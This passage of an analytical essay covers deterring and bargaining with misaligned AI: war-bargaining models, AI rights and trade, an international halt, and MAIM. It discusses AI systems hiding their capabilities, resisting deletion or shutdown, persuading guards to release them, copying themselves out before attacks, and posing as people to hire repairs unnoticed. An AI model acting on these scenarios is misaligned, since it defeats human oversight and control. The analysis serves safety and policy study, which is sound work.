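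Researchers at RAND have tried to design defences based on these limits. *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, sets out a framework for identifying them. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, builds on that work with a story in which Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan progresses from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add layers of defence. They keep their keys offline, block radio signals, adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

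A one-time pad combines a message with a random key of the same length, which the sender and recipient use once and then destroy. For every possible message of that length, there is a key that would have produced the same coded text, so anyone who intercepts the text, even a superintelligence, learns only how long the message may be.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater want layers of defence that deny, delay and expose an attack, though they do not promise perfect protection. Each layer would make AIvan use more time, computing power or energy and give people another chance to notice the attack. This is deterrence by denial. It suits the opponent Bostrom described, because a system that attacks only when it is sure of winning should be wary of any step that might reveal its plans.

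They say much the same about persuasion, which is "not assured" to work and may alert people if it fails. An organisation can require several people to approve an action, or split a secret among several people who must combine their parts. If an AI system had to persuade five guards and had an even chance with each, it would succeed about 3 per cent of the time, provided the guards decided independently.

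### Getting round a limit

The guards may not decide independently. Five people who would each refuse a bribe might all obey the same forged order, and an AI system could search thousands of sites for the one with careless staff. Yudkowsky tested persuasion informally by playing an AI that tried to talk volunteers into letting it out of confinement. He won some of these games and lost others, which fits the claim that persuasion is uncertain, but a much stronger AI might be more persuasive than a human.

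*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) considers it unlikely that an AI system would break a hard limit, and more likely that it would find an unexpected way to invalidate the assumptions of whoever was relying on the limit. One-time pads, which are mathematically secure as long as no page is reused, have failed in this way. During the Second World War, the people printing the Soviet Union's pads duplicated some pages, and American codebreakers later read parts of about three thousand secret messages.

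Some of the supposed limits are also only conjectures. The one-time pad is provably secure, but most everyday encryption relies on unproved beliefs about which problems are hard to compute. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have already produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how quickly certain logic problems become harder as they grow. A refutation alone would not break any code, but it would be a reason not to treat every accepted belief about computation as a law of nature.

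An attacker only has to do better than people, not reach these limits. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that a small advantage in intelligence can bring disproportionate gains even when problems are extremely hard to solve exactly. The chess engine Stockfish cannot calculate perfect play from the opening position, but it beats every human player. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post about how chaos limits prediction, replied that there was still "ample headroom" above human ability.

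The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) gives the example of a chimpanzee that feels safe from humans up a tree because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. All of these obey the laws of physics, but the chimpanzee is wrong about what those laws permit, and people could be too. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from their list of limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing.

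The most serious difficulty is that mathematical proof cannot guarantee the safety of much of what people need to protect. No defence against a new virus, for example, offers the provable security that a one-time pad can give a launch order. Even where such defences are possible, nobody has rebuilt the world's power grids, laboratories and hospitals around them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call their proposal a hypothesis that researchers still have to formalise and test.

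### How large the gap becomes, and how soon

The two sides could accept much of each other's reasoning. An AI system could be subject to every physical limit and still be far enough ahead to disarm people, and a system could be dangerous for years before it could defeat them. The two sides disagree about how far AI will pull ahead of people, and about whether there will be a long period in which an AI system could try to seize power but could not count on succeeding. During that period, a threat or an offer might still influence it. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* sets out the argument that such a system might cooperate if people gave it the option.

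Writers on rivalry between states have considered how large a lead would be decisive. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* says that a country with a superintelligence would probably have to undermine MAD to gain a monopoly on power. It calls this "a high bar" but says new weapons might clear it. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), argues that a decisive lead would not require "godlike advances". It says automated factories could produce billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors, and within years older armed forces would be "hopelessly outclassed". An AI system that controlled those factories itself might not need to find an enemy's submarines if it could shoot down their missiles.

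Physical limits support the optimists' case more by slowing the growth of the gap than by limiting its eventual size. Even a brilliant design for an interceptor has to be tested and manufactured, and people might notice at any stage, unless AI systems already ran the factories and the work looked like ordinary business. The length of the middle period therefore depends partly on how fast AI systems improve and partly on how much of the economy and the armed forces people hand over to them.

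## The case that war is likely even between near-equals

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Simon Goldstein (2025) considers misaligned AI systems of roughly human-level power. He thinks they and humans might well fight even during a middle period when each side could hurt the other badly, which is when something like nuclear deterrence might seem most likely to work. The AI side could be one system, many copies of one model or a coalition of different systems. It would not have to be a state, and the war could look more like an insurgency than an invasion.

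### Why a deal should beat a war

Goldstein starts from the puzzle of why wars happen at all, which the political scientist James Fearon examined in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Whatever division of the spoils a war would produce, both sides would do better to agree on it beforehand and keep what the fighting would have destroyed.

Take a prize worth 1, which might be land, energy or computing power. Side A would win a war with probability p, the winner would take everything, and the war would destroy a share d of the prize. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Each side prefers any peaceful share larger than its own figure, so a deal suits both if A's share lies between

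p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

The width of this range is d, the amount war would destroy. (Goldstein's wording gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the least B would accept, not the most A could get.) In his example, p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, so war is worth 0.4 to each side, and both would do better with any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

Both sides can prefer a settlement to war even when they are unequal. If A has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the bargaining range runs from 0.72 to 0.92, and the weaker side can still hold out for 0.08. An AI system that would almost certainly win still has a reason to settle, though perhaps on terms people would hate. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) points out that bargaining guarantees each party only what it would get if the bargaining failed. A peaceful agreement could leave people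 worse off than they were before AI.

Some issues look impossible to divide, such as whether people may switch a system off. Fearon doubted that these disputes cause many wars, because the parties can trade one issue against another or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) adds that both sides always do better with a lottery that has the same odds as the war than with the war itself, as long as the loser honours the result.

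Humans and an AI system can bargain, in the sense used here, without holding talks. As Mohseni notes, it is enough that what each party does affects the other, so an AI system that plans around people's reactions is already bargaining with them. A reader of the forum version of *Will AI and humanity go to war?* objected that an AI disaster might be more like a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. The objection is right about a system that ignores how people will respond, but deterrence would not work on that system either.

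### When each side expects to win

Now suppose that people and the AI system disagree about p, and each puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent, with d still 0.2. Each then values war at 0.56, so their minimum demands add up to 1.12, and no division of a prize worth 1 can meet both. If each put its chance at 60 per cent, each would demand at least 0.48, and any deal that gave people between 0.48 and 0.52 would satisfy both sides. In general, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to no more than 1/(1 − d), which is 125 per cent here.

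Goldstein gives many reasons to expect humans and AI to disagree about p, the chance that one side would win a war. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning. There would be no earlier war between people and AI to learn from, biological weapons might not affect a computer, and AI systems often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar settings. He concedes that these reasons show only that the outcome would be hard to predict. Two equally unsure sides might both settle on even odds and make a deal.

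He argues that uncertainty can lead to disagreement because AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently from people, and because people are likely to be overconfident. Officials who see AI as a docile tool might put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent. If d = 0.2, they would then concede at most 0.2 of the prize, and any AI system that put its own chance of winning above 25 per cent would rather fight.

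In Fearon's terms, these are failures of reasoning. Two fully rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must have private information and a reason not to share it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced the improvement, and explaining its plan of attack could have ruined the plan.

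An AI system could easily be in Japan's position. To prove that it could win, it might have to reveal the security flaw it planned to exploit, and people would then fix the flaw.

A system might also prefer to look weak. In Mohseni's model, people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable. If hiding is easy enough and highly capable systems are not too common, all of them hide their abilities, including those that share human goals. People would then tend to overrate their own chances, and even if they discovered the concealment, they could not treat it as a sign of hostility.

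### When one side is growing stronger

War can also break out between parties that agree on each side's odds of winning. In a commitment problem, both would prefer some deal to war, but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it.

Suppose people and an AI system are dividing 100 units of resources, of which 10 arrive in the first round and 90 in the second. If they fight in the first round, each side has an even chance of winning. Both sides know that by the second round, people's chance will have fallen to 10 per cent. A war in either round destroys a fifth of the resources not yet divided, and the winner takes the rest.

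If people attack now, they can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 units. If they wait, the most the system can give them today is all 10 units. In the second round, it could expect 0.9 × 72 = 64.8 units from a war, so it would leave people no more than 25.2. Waiting would therefore give people at most 10 + 25.2 = 35.2 units, so they attack.

Splitting everything evenly would have given each side 50 units, compared with 40 from war. But people can work out in advance that in the second round the system would get 45 units by keeping its word and 64.8 by breaking it. As Fearon stresses, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not fear that its rival will attack. In this example, that peace could leave people with as little as 7.2 of the later 90 units.

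Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for this kind of reason, to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks Germany's fear of growing Russian power made its leaders more willing to risk a war, but probably did not cause the First World War by itself.

Whether war can be avoided depends heavily on how fast power shifts. In Powell's many-round version of the model, war becomes unavoidable between patient opponents if one side's chance of winning drops between rounds by more than d/(1 − d). With d = 0.2, the threshold is 25 percentage points. Smaller drops leave room for a deal in each round. Goldstein expects AI power to rise in large steps, because some abilities appear suddenly as developers use more data and computing power, and because AI systems will increasingly help to improve AI.

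Germany could not stop Russia's growth without a war, but AI developers can decline to build the next system. In Mohseni's model, people halt development whenever they expect a worse bargain afterwards, even if both sides could have gained from going ahead. People lose far less by halting than they would in a war. But a system that wanted to become more capable would lose from a halt, and might resist it.

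Goldstein expects self-improvement and off-switches to be especially hard to bargain over, because any concession on them changes the balance of power. Territory such as the Golan Heights poses the same problem, since whoever holds the high ground is better placed to demand more. But according to Powell, later work by Fearon found that such concessions need not lead to war if each shifts power only slightly. People and an AI system might therefore find it easier to bargain over separate switches for many data centres than over one master switch.

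### Wars without stopping places

Once a war has begun, both sides may still want to limit it. Goldstein models their choice as a game called a stag hunt. The table gives the payoff to the side choosing the row.

| | The other side fights a total war | The other side limits the war |
|---|---|---|
| Fight a total war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Limit the war | 0 | 0.4 |

Each side does best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. If q is the probability a side gives to the other's restraint, limiting the war is worth 0.4q to that side, and total war is worth 0.1 + 0.2q. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if q is above 50 per cent.

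Schelling argued that enemies can become this confident without a formal agreement by using focal points, which are options that each side expects the other to notice. Two strangers who will win a prize if they pick the same number without talking tend to choose 1. In war, the focal point might be a coastline, a border, the difference between soldiers and civilians, or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits work best when each side can retaliate in kind, so that each spares the other's cities to protect its own.

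AI systems may have no cities for humans to spare in a war. They might have no civilians either, since any of them might be able to fight. A ban on germ warfare would protect only people. AI data centres may be inside human cities, where even a carefully limited attack on them could kill many people.

Failure to coordinate is the weakest of Goldstein's causes of war, although it might make a war much worse. Fearon found it far-fetched that two governments in a stag hunt would fail to agree if coordination were their only problem, because they could simply talk, and Powell also considers the explanation weak. Talking may help less than Fearon supposed under Goldstein's payoffs, because a side that secretly planned a total war would get 0.3 instead of 0.1 by persuading the other to hold back. A promise of restraint would therefore prove little. But people and AI systems could design their own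 landmarks for coordination in advance, such as a list of protected sites, instead of relying on those that human armies happen to share.

### What a threat of mutual destruction changes

In this model, MAD corresponds to a very large d. A larger d widens the range of deals both sides would accept and makes it harder for overconfidence or a shift in power to eliminate that range. Either one would have to exceed d/(1 − d) to do so. In the table, overconfidence is the amount by which the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning sum to more than 100 per cent.

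| Share of the prize that war destroys | Overconfidence, or sudden fall in one side's chances, that a deal can survive |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 30% | 43 points |
| 40% | 67 points |
| 50% | 100 points |

If war would destroy half the prize, two sides that are each certain of winning would still do at least as well by splitting the whole prize evenly instead of fighting. In theory, then, if war is destructive enough, there is room for a deal however badly the sides misjudge each other's strength and however fast power shifts. This makes the argument for MAD stronger than Goldstein's conclusions suggest.

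This depends on both sides agreeing about d, the share of the prize that a war would destroy. The threat of destruction does not remove uncertainty about the other side's strength or make its promises trustworthy, and both problems can apply to the threat itself. Suppose each side is equally likely to win, and people believe that a war would destroy 60 per cent of the prize. They expect the AI system to accept anything above 0.2, so they offer 0.3. But the system has secretly found a way to disable most of their weapons and expects a war to destroy only 10 per cent, so it will refuse anything below 0.45. War follows, although both sides would have preferred an even split.

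The threat of mutual destruction may also weaken with time. In the two-round example, suppose war would destroy 60 per cent today but only 10 per cent later, because the system has protected itself in the meantime. Attacking now is worth only 20 units to people, while waiting could bring them up to 27, so they may well wait. In the second round they would get at most 17 of the 90 units. The threat would have kept the peace just long enough for the system to protect itself.

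Maintaining a threat is also expensive, which most models of war leave out. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. People deterring AI systems would also have to forgo all the useful work they could not hand over without losing control of the machines. An advantage to attacking first would further narrow the range of deals both sides would accept. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) sets out a game in which conflict is the only stable outcome once the AI system stands to gain from confrontation.

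### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein does show that people and AI systems would lack several things that help human enemies avoid war, and his remedies are meant to supply them. But he does not estimate the chance of war, and his argument does not show that war is more likely than peace. Many states distrust each other's promises and hide their strength without ever fighting. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

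To reduce disagreement about the odds, he recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and systems that analyse evidence much as people do. To prevent sudden shifts in power, he would limit how fast AI capabilities grow and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. These limits address the cause directly, because if the odds in the two-round example stayed even, waiting could be worth up to 64 units to people, compared with 40 from attacking. But the limit on growth would have to bind every developer, and an AI system that wanted to improve itself would have a grievance.

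Other proposals would make the two sides more alike. Developers could keep civilian AI systems clearly separate from military ones, or give AI systems bodies so that they too would have reason to fear physical weapons. People could also give them a territory, such as Antarctica, with a border that both sides could respect. This is riskier than the other proposals, since it would also give a hostile system the safe headquarters that Karnofsky expected one to seek. Goldstein borrows another idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 proposed publishing "price lists" for acts of war. Each human city might be matched with a cluster of computers that people would destroy if AI systems attacked the city. This limited form of deterrence by punishment is easier to believe than a threat to destroy everything at once.

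Goldstein would also make it harder for AI systems to unite, by building them on different designs and giving them loyalties to different countries. He hopes that trade, supported by property and contract rights for AI systems, would make peace more valuable. He would give them a place in democratic institutions, since democracies rarely fight one another. Some of these aims conflict, because a divided AI side would be less likely to win a war but might have nobody who could agree to peace on its behalf and enforce it.

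### Promises that an AI system could prove

The most hopeful reply to Goldstein is that AI systems might be able to make binding promises that human governments cannot. States break agreements partly because no higher authority can force them to comply. *Freeing Thucydides*, a forum essay about rival powers, suggests that AI could enforce agreements, because a system controlling weapons might come with strong guarantees that it would follow certain rules indefinitely. AI systems acting for each side could inspect each other's weights, place them in joint custody, or train a successor together to enforce the deal.

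DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, describes how such promises could depend on what the other side has promised. For example, an AI might commit to demanding everything if it could prove that its opponent would give in, and to accepting no less than half otherwise.

In the two-round example, only the AI system would need this ability. People would have no reason to break the even split in the second round, because the split would give them 45 units and a war would give them only 7.2. If they could be sure that the system would keep the bargain too, they would have no reason to attack in the first round.

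Verification is the main difficulty. *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that inspecting a model's weights does not by itself show how the model will behave, and it relies on highly capable AI systems to check one another. In a conflict with AI, people would have to check the AI themselves or trust another AI system to do it. A commenter on the essay asked whether AI would ease agreement faster than it raised each side's fear of losing everything.

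DiGiovanni's model also concerns two AI systems, and firm commitments can cause a fight even between them. If one system has bound itself to demand half the prize and the other 70 per cent, neither can back down. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues more generally that bargaining fails because the parties have reasons to keep information private. Greater ability does not remove those reasons, so better AI may not solve the problem by default.

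Mohseni adds that any device for enforcing a promise would have to bind a party that might later become smart enough to get around it, and that the terms would reflect each side's bargaining power when they agreed. People should therefore build such a device while they can still halt the move to more capable and independent AI. In the two-round example, the system has a reason to accept an even split only in the first round. By the second, it can expect 64.8 of the remaining 90 units from a war, so it has no reason to settle for 45.

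## The case for something other than a balance of threats

Some writers would rather not rely on threats against AI systems. They propose giving AI systems a stake in peace through law and trade, stopping anyone from building a system too strong to deter, or having governments threaten one another's AI projects before such a system exists.

### Rights that make peace pay

Goldstein's hope that trade would make peace more valuable comes from his work with Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. The developer may retrain or delete the system at will, and often has good reason to. For example, a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the company than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent.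 If the system resists, the police and perhaps the army will side with its owner, so the system has a motive to disable them too. Everybody shares the risk of such a conflict, although the company gets most of the benefit of shutting the system down.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs. Each side either attacks, by trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignores the other and pursues its own goals. Switching a system off or retraining it counts as a human attack. The table gives the humans' payoff first.

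| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the AIs hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, and the AIs face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. Mutual attack is the game's only equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. Economists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

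Threats of punishment do not help here, because a system that already expects deletion has little left to lose. A promise not to delete it might help, but only within narrow limits. Let T be what humans leave to AIs that obey them. The AIs prefer obeying to fighting only if T is above 1,000. Humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone only if they keep more than 3,000 of the 5,000, so T must also be below 2,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, T would have to be above 1,000 and below 999, which is impossible. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, since everything it gave them would come out of the humans' share.

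Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs some rights that companies have: to make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time that the AI could use as it liked. In the model, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends trade for good. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have by attacking.

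There is some evidence that trade has this effect among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases was improving so fast that it might soon no longer need the other.

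### How much trade would be enough

The figure of 1,667 deals makes peace look easier than it would be. In the model, an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it lost all its earlier earnings. A real AI system could trade for years, keep the proceeds and then attack. Only the trade it still expects can restrain it, so that trade must always be worth more than an attack.

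The model also leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally require more deals, but if the impatience is great enough, no number of deals is sufficient. Suppose each deal has a probability c of being the last. Future trade is then worth 3/c on average, which exceeds 5,000 only if c is below 0.06 per cent. With one deal a day, the chance of trade ending within a year would have to be below about 20 per cent. The payoffs are illustrative, and larger deals would raise that limit, but the rights would still have to protect an AI system from replacement reliably enough for it to plan years ahead.

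Even when trade is valuable, the two sides are in a stag hunt, where a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to trade. If it is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17 per cent. Salib and Goldstein favour granting the rights early, while AIs are still too weak to demand them and people could take everything the AIs produce. People would be giving something up, so granting the rights would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

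The original game also has only two players, who each choose once. Salib and Goldstein defend treating AIs as one player because millions of copies with the same goals might act together, and because the first human-level system might draw investment away from others. Humans are harder to treat as one player. A company might want to delete a system that its customers depend on, and a rival company might offer to shelter it. Different AI systems might not act together either. In a single round, neither side can test the other with a small concession or respond to a small betrayal before risking everything.

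Repeated trade answers this last complaint only if AIs already have rights. The claim that war is the default without those rights still rests on the single-round game and its payoffs. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought only 2,500, because it wrecked an economy that both sides used, each side would do better to hold back as long as the other did, even without new rights. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their model is therefore more useful for designing a remedy than for predicting a war.

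### What people could still sell

Trade keeps the peace only while people have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to offer even after AIs are better at every task. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI system with the goal of finding as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to look after its servers so that it could use all its computing power to find primes.

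This works if the AI is short of something that people do not need, such as specialised chips. If it is short of energy, which people need to live, it would do better to maintain the servers itself and take the energy. A very capable AI could be in either position. It might solve its energy shortage with fusion reactors, for example, and then find that chips were the limit.

Rights could also help an AI system pay for a later attack. Salib and Goldstein admit that a system might trade peacefully until it was rich and powerful enough not to need peace. They would make its rights conditional on duties, such as not improving itself without human oversight, not buying weapons and recording how it used its computing power. They would also deny it the rights to privacy and to reproduce. Fines and bans could deter an AI with property and income because, unlike a system already marked for deletion,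 it would have something to lose.

These rights need not rule out an off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law already balances rights against one another and could let people switch off a dangerous system that had rights, with procedural safeguards. But the AI system would need to believe that people would use the switch only under those safeguards. Otherwise, it would again have reason to expect deletion whatever it did.

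Besides trade, Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand" that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs seized control, and compare it to a nuclear second-strike capability. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would also make an attack riskier for AIs. Trade would make peace more valuable, but people would still need some way to make war damaging for AIs. No arrangement of this kind would restrain an AI that could win with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from people.

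### Never creating the stronger party

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares, expect developers to eventually build such an AI if nobody stops them. If it could disarm people and break any bargain with them, people would need to act before it exists, while they are still the stronger party. They might not get a second chance after losing that position. This is the argument for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

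MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay that presents only its author's views, notes that Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI in a 2023 TIME article. He wrote that participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." The essay itself proposes setting limits early, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Inspectors can look for factories and large buildings much more easily than they can judge what a new model is about to learn.

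A halt to AI development would remove the motive for preventive war in the bargaining model, because people would no longer expect to grow weaker relative to AI. RAND researchers who studied how people could fight a rogue AI concluded that preventing one matters most. But a halt would not disarm any dangerous system that already existed, so governments would have to agree to it before they knew exactly at what point AI becomes dangerous.

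The proposal assumes that governments can detect AI progress and stop it before it reaches superintelligence. Better algorithms could make this harder, because developers would need fewer chips to reach the same ability and the limits on computing power would have to keep falling. A halt would also delay medicines and other benefits, which would give governments and companies a reason to leave the agreement. Salib and Goldstein accept that a ban might be wise if it were feasible, but they point to political, strategic and practical obstacles. They plan for a world in which the ban fails.

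### Threatening governments instead of AI systems

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a plan to restrain AI development without first requiring a treaty. A government that saw that a rival was close to building superintelligence would sabotage the project covertly and, if that failed, move on to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Expecting this, each government would avoid seeking sole control of superintelligence.

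MAIM's name recalls MAD, but under MAIM a government threatens to act before its rival has a weapon it could use, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and call it preemption, though it is closer to preventive attack.

MAIM also differs from deterring an AI system because the threatened party is a government, which knows what a ruined data centre costs and can order its developers to stop. Nobody has to work out what an AI values or whether it believes human promises. But once a hostile superintelligence exists, the threat has failed, and MAIM offers no way to restrain the system.

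Critics have asked what exactly would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. The MIRI essay objects that this red line is too close to the danger, because a project might go from permitted work to a decisive lead before anyone could respond. Developers could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Even developers may not know how close they are, because new abilities often come from general improvements and they can add more after training.

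Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and other states seem unwilling to test the threshold. But this comparison addresses only uncertainty about where the line is, not about whether someone has crossed it. Everyone would notice if the power grid went down, whereas a rival might not know that AI systems in a closed laboratory had taken over the research.

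Visibility is therefore a harder problem than wording, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* centres its critique on it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage could push governments to accept inspections. The MIRI essay argues that this is circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but is counting on the threat to get them. The government could instead threaten targets that are easier to find, such as ordinary data centres or other industries, but that would bring it closer to war.

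### Whether sabotage would be enough

Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that AI projects are vulnerable. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily hide them underground. Security at most laboratories is poor, and rivals could cut off supplies of the best chips for months or years.

However, damaging a project is easier than ending it. The MIRI essay notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. Developers can restore a saved version of a model, and their hardware may be spread across many sites and owners. In war games the essay's author had seen, the United States and China slowed each other's projects through sabotage but did not stop them. The author admits that this is a small sample.

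Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a further objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja discuss. A government that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to escape sabotage.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 1,000 to a government, the attempt costs 50, and giving up is worth nothing. The government should continue unless sabotage has more than a 95 per cent chance of stopping it. If protecting the project doubles the cost to 100, that threshold falls to 90 per cent. If the cost stays at 50 but successful sabotage also does 500 worth of damage to the rest of the country, it falls to about 63 per cent. Punishment of this kind would make up for unreliable sabotage, but would also make escalation more likely. Deterring a government that expected its rival to win if it gave up would take an even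 stronger threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. Preparing for sabotage would take money and time away from research, and a government that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. They want MAIM to give governments some years to build a system of verification. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts that one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that automated research could turn a short lead into a very long one.

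The extra years might not make AI safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that governments competing under MAIM would want AI systems that strongly favoured their own side and policed their rivals. Those traits could encourage the systems to seek power, and so make them more likely to turn against people. The threat also has to be widely known and believed before anyone does what it is meant to deter. Better hardware and algorithms would probably make the arrangement temporary.

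### Who would still be under threat

| Answer | Who must hold back | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and trade | People and AI systems | Courts that AIs trust, and work they would rather pay people to do | An AI can win cheaply and gains nothing from trade |
| International halt | Governments and developers | Detectable chips and data centres, and countries willing to enforce the limits | Someone can build a dangerous system out of sight |
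| MAIM | Governments | Early knowledge of rivals' progress, and sabotage that does lasting damage | Sabotage comes too late or only causes a delay |

Law and trade would give people and AI systems more to lose from conflict, though each could still harm the other. A successful halt to building superintelligence would spare people from having to deter one, but governments would have to threaten any country that tried to build it. Enforcing the halt could look much like MAIM with an earlier and more visible red line. But a halt would forbid the dangerous system to everyone, whereas MAIM is meant mainly to prevent one country from reaching it alone.

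A halt could also support trade, because Salib and Goldstein's scheme lasts longer if AIs do not quickly outgrow people. MAIM fits less well with trade, because a data centre that a foreign government threatens to bomb may house AI systems with goals of their own, and each would have a reason to get a copy of itself out before the attack.

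## How long AI systems will need people, and how fast the balance is moving

AI Impacts' argument that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI system holds only while the system needs people. A settlement like the one Goldstein describes is also easier to keep when neither side's strength is changing quickly. Humans and AI systems might reach rough parity, where neither side could expect to defeat the other without unacceptable losses. How long that parity lasted would depend on how fast AI capabilities grow and how fast machines take over the physical work that keeps AI systems running.

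### The work that keeps AI running

An AI system runs on chips that need constant electricity and cooling, and technicians replace the parts that fail. New chips come from factories called fabs, which etch circuits into wafers of very pure silicon. The silicon is made from quartz, which people have to mine and ship.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, points out that ability alone is not enough for this. AI systems might know how to run a power station but be unable to run it because people had never installed the necessary robots.

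Some of this work would be much easier to take over than the rest.

| Work | Could robots do it? | Could an AI system get people to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Control rooms are fairly easy to automate, but repairs in awkward places are hard | Yes, since utility workers would simply carry on with their jobs |
| Repairs in data centres | Probably early, because the buildings and parts are standardised | Yes, through ordinary maintenance contracts |
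| Making chips | Much of the routine work, but finding and fixing faults takes experience | Only with specialists, who are few and hard to replace |
| Mining and transport | Much of the digging and driving, but less of the loading and repair | Yes, and with little training if the system gives directions |

For most of these jobs, hiring people would be simpler than building robots. An AI system with money and a plausible company name could pay for repairs without revealing that no person was in charge. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes incidents in which AI agents have already posed as people online.

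The people who make chips are the hardest to replace, because so much of what they know is unwritten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories.

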